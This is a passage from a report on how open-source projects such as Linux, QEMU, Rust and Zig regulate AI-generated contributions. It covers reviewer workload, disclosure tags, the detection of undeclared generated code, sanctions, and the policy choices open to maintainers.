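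RedMonk also finds that most policies put quality and reviewers' time before copyright. It rated each policy by closely reading its wording, and acknowledges that other researchers might classify some policies differently. According to RedMonk's accompanying article, *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), the collection grew from 32 organisations to 70 within weeks as readers sent in more.

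Rules on AI-written discussion are further evidence that workload matters more than law. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbid AI-written comments, discussions or reviews, almost twice the share that forbid generated code. A comment creates hardly any copyright risk, so maintainers must have other reasons for banning it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gives three reasons for the main repository of the Rust programming language: polished work no longer proves that a contributor understands it, reviewers were already short of time, and people waste reviewers' time by copying messages to and from a model.

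The developers of Zig, another programming language, ban AI partly because reviewing a model's patch doesn't help them gain a trustworthy contributor. They spend time on a newcomer's first patch in the hope that it will. This reason for the ban would remain even if a court ruling removed all legal risk from generated code.

Submissions can be extremely numerous or large. Bennée reports that one account sent QEMU 120 seemingly valid bug reports within a few minutes. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes how a member of the technical committee of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, used Claude Code to produce a 19,000-line change. More than 80 developers then signed a petition for a project-wide ban.

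### Disclosure tags

In the larger survey, 48.8% of the policies require contributors to disclose AI use. When a policy specifies where, the disclosure usually goes in the description of the proposed change, and otherwise mostly in the commit message. The commit message is better for tracing code later, because it stays in the Git history even if the project moves to another host.

Projects have no common format for disclosing AI assistance. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model, and rejects the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add automatically. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By". The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that names a model as co-author.

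In the summer of 2026, kernel developers argued about their "Assisted-by" tag, which originally named the tool and the model version. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026) circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names were free advertising and of little use to reviewers. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. In *Documentation*, Jeff Layton (2026) proposed dropping the requirement altogether, since not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the data was for.

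Senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman opposed this in *Documentation*. He didn't care what the tag said, but he wanted to know before reviewing a patch whether a model had helped write it, because he reviews such patches differently. The Linux kernel has since dropped the model names but kept the tag, according to Hora and colleagues.

Reviewers probably find it more useful to know what the model did than what it is called. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who also works on the kernel, had his agent write "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", much like the line Bonzini proposed for QEMU.

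Tags are also a poor measure of AI use, because studies of self-declared use, such as *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, can count only the developers who mention it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that links explicit AI policies to more disclosure. Clear rules may encourage contributors to disclose AI use, or projects whose contributors already disclose it may be more likely to write rules.

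### Suspicion, and code discovered later

Maintainers have no reliable way to recognise generated code. When Tsirkin asked what "suspected" meant in QEMU's ban, Berrangé answered that it meant a reviewer seeing obvious signs of AI slop or invented facts that the contributor hasn't declared. That standard catches careless people but misses developers who edit the output well, because they leave no obvious signs. Bennée wrote in September 2026 that slop had become harder to identify and the reports more plausible.

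Wrong accusations are the other problem. Suppose 20 of 100 patches contain undeclared AI code, and reviewers recognise 80% of these but also suspect 5% of the honest ones. They would reject 16 AI patches and four honest ones, so one accusation in five would be wrong, and they would still miss four AI patches. ai-policy.dev's *Human Responsible* (2026), a policy that projects can copy, lets maintainers close a submission on suspicion and includes an advance apology for mistakes.

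The most common sanction for low-quality AI contributions is closing them. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against such contributions, of which 91 were threats to close them with little or no review, 39 were threats to ban the user, and 26 were bans on agents that work without supervision. The Ghostty terminal project keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI work, which other projects may consult. Such a list could do lasting damage to someone accused by mistake.

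Vanek reports that an Nvidia engineer's patch was released in Linux 6.15 before anyone disclosed that a model had written it. The kernel had no AI policy at the time, and the episode prompted its developers to write one.

A project that discovers AI-generated code in its codebase doesn't have to remove it for copyright reasons merely because a model wrote it. Maintainers can first ask the contributor which parts are generated, then run a snippet scanner on those parts and handle any copied code as they would if a person had copied it. If they find none, they can keep the code, though a project that bans AI-generated contributions may still remove it to enforce the ban.

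The amount of work needed to remove a contributor's code depends on how much they submitted. Git can list every commit by one person, but if that person sent 300 over two years and others have since edited the same files, nobody can simply undo them. Bonzini's limits would help, since the affected code would mostly be tests, documentation and small fixes.

### Choices for a maintainer

A complete ban is the easiest rule to state, and reviewers don't have to argue about how much AI is too much. It suits a project that would struggle to remove copied code later, a copyleft project that wants to be sure it can enforce its licence, or a small team with no time for more patches. The drawback is that honest contributors leave or write everything by hand, while dishonest ones keep using AI. Coding agents are also hard to avoid now, as a study that Hora and colleagues cite found traces of them in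 76% of new GitHub projects.

Libreboot, which replaces a computer's built-in start-up software, dropped its total ban on AI-generated code in November 2026 and now tries to reduce such code while allowing exceptions when necessary (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed changing the existing AI policy of QGIS, a mapping program, to a strict ban.

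A maintainer can instead allow AI only for low-risk work, as Bonzini proposed. This gives the project some of the benefit and limits the harm from mistakes, but somebody has to define "low-risk". The game engine Godot presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial, partly because such short changes generally can't be subject to copyright. A line limit is easy to check, but a contributor can get round it by splitting a large change into several small patches. Copyright can also protect a short passage if it is distinctive enough.

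Most projects with a policy accept generated code if a human understands it and takes responsibility for it, and about half also require disclosure. This approach keeps contributors who are willing to comply, and disclosure shows reviewers what to check more carefully and leaves a record in case the law changes. Neither requirement makes copying less likely, so a project that adopts them should also scan larger contributions for copied code. The approach works best where maintainers know most of the contributors, because they can trust a promise from someone with ten years of good patches more than one from a new account.

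Some projects treat AI like any other tool. ClickHouse's developers compare it to a code editor and don't ask contributors to their database to disclose its use. This avoids arguments about disclosure tags, and it is reasonable for a permissively licensed project with good tests and paid reviewers. But if a court later decides that generated code has a legal defect, the maintainers won't know which files to check.

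Maintainers who don't want to write their own rules can copy one of the four policies in ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies*, which range from full permission to a complete ban. They can expect to revise it, since projects have already revised about half of the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked. Maintainers who can't decide have a good reason to start with a stricter policy, because they can always allow generated code later but can't easily find and remove code they accepted without a label.
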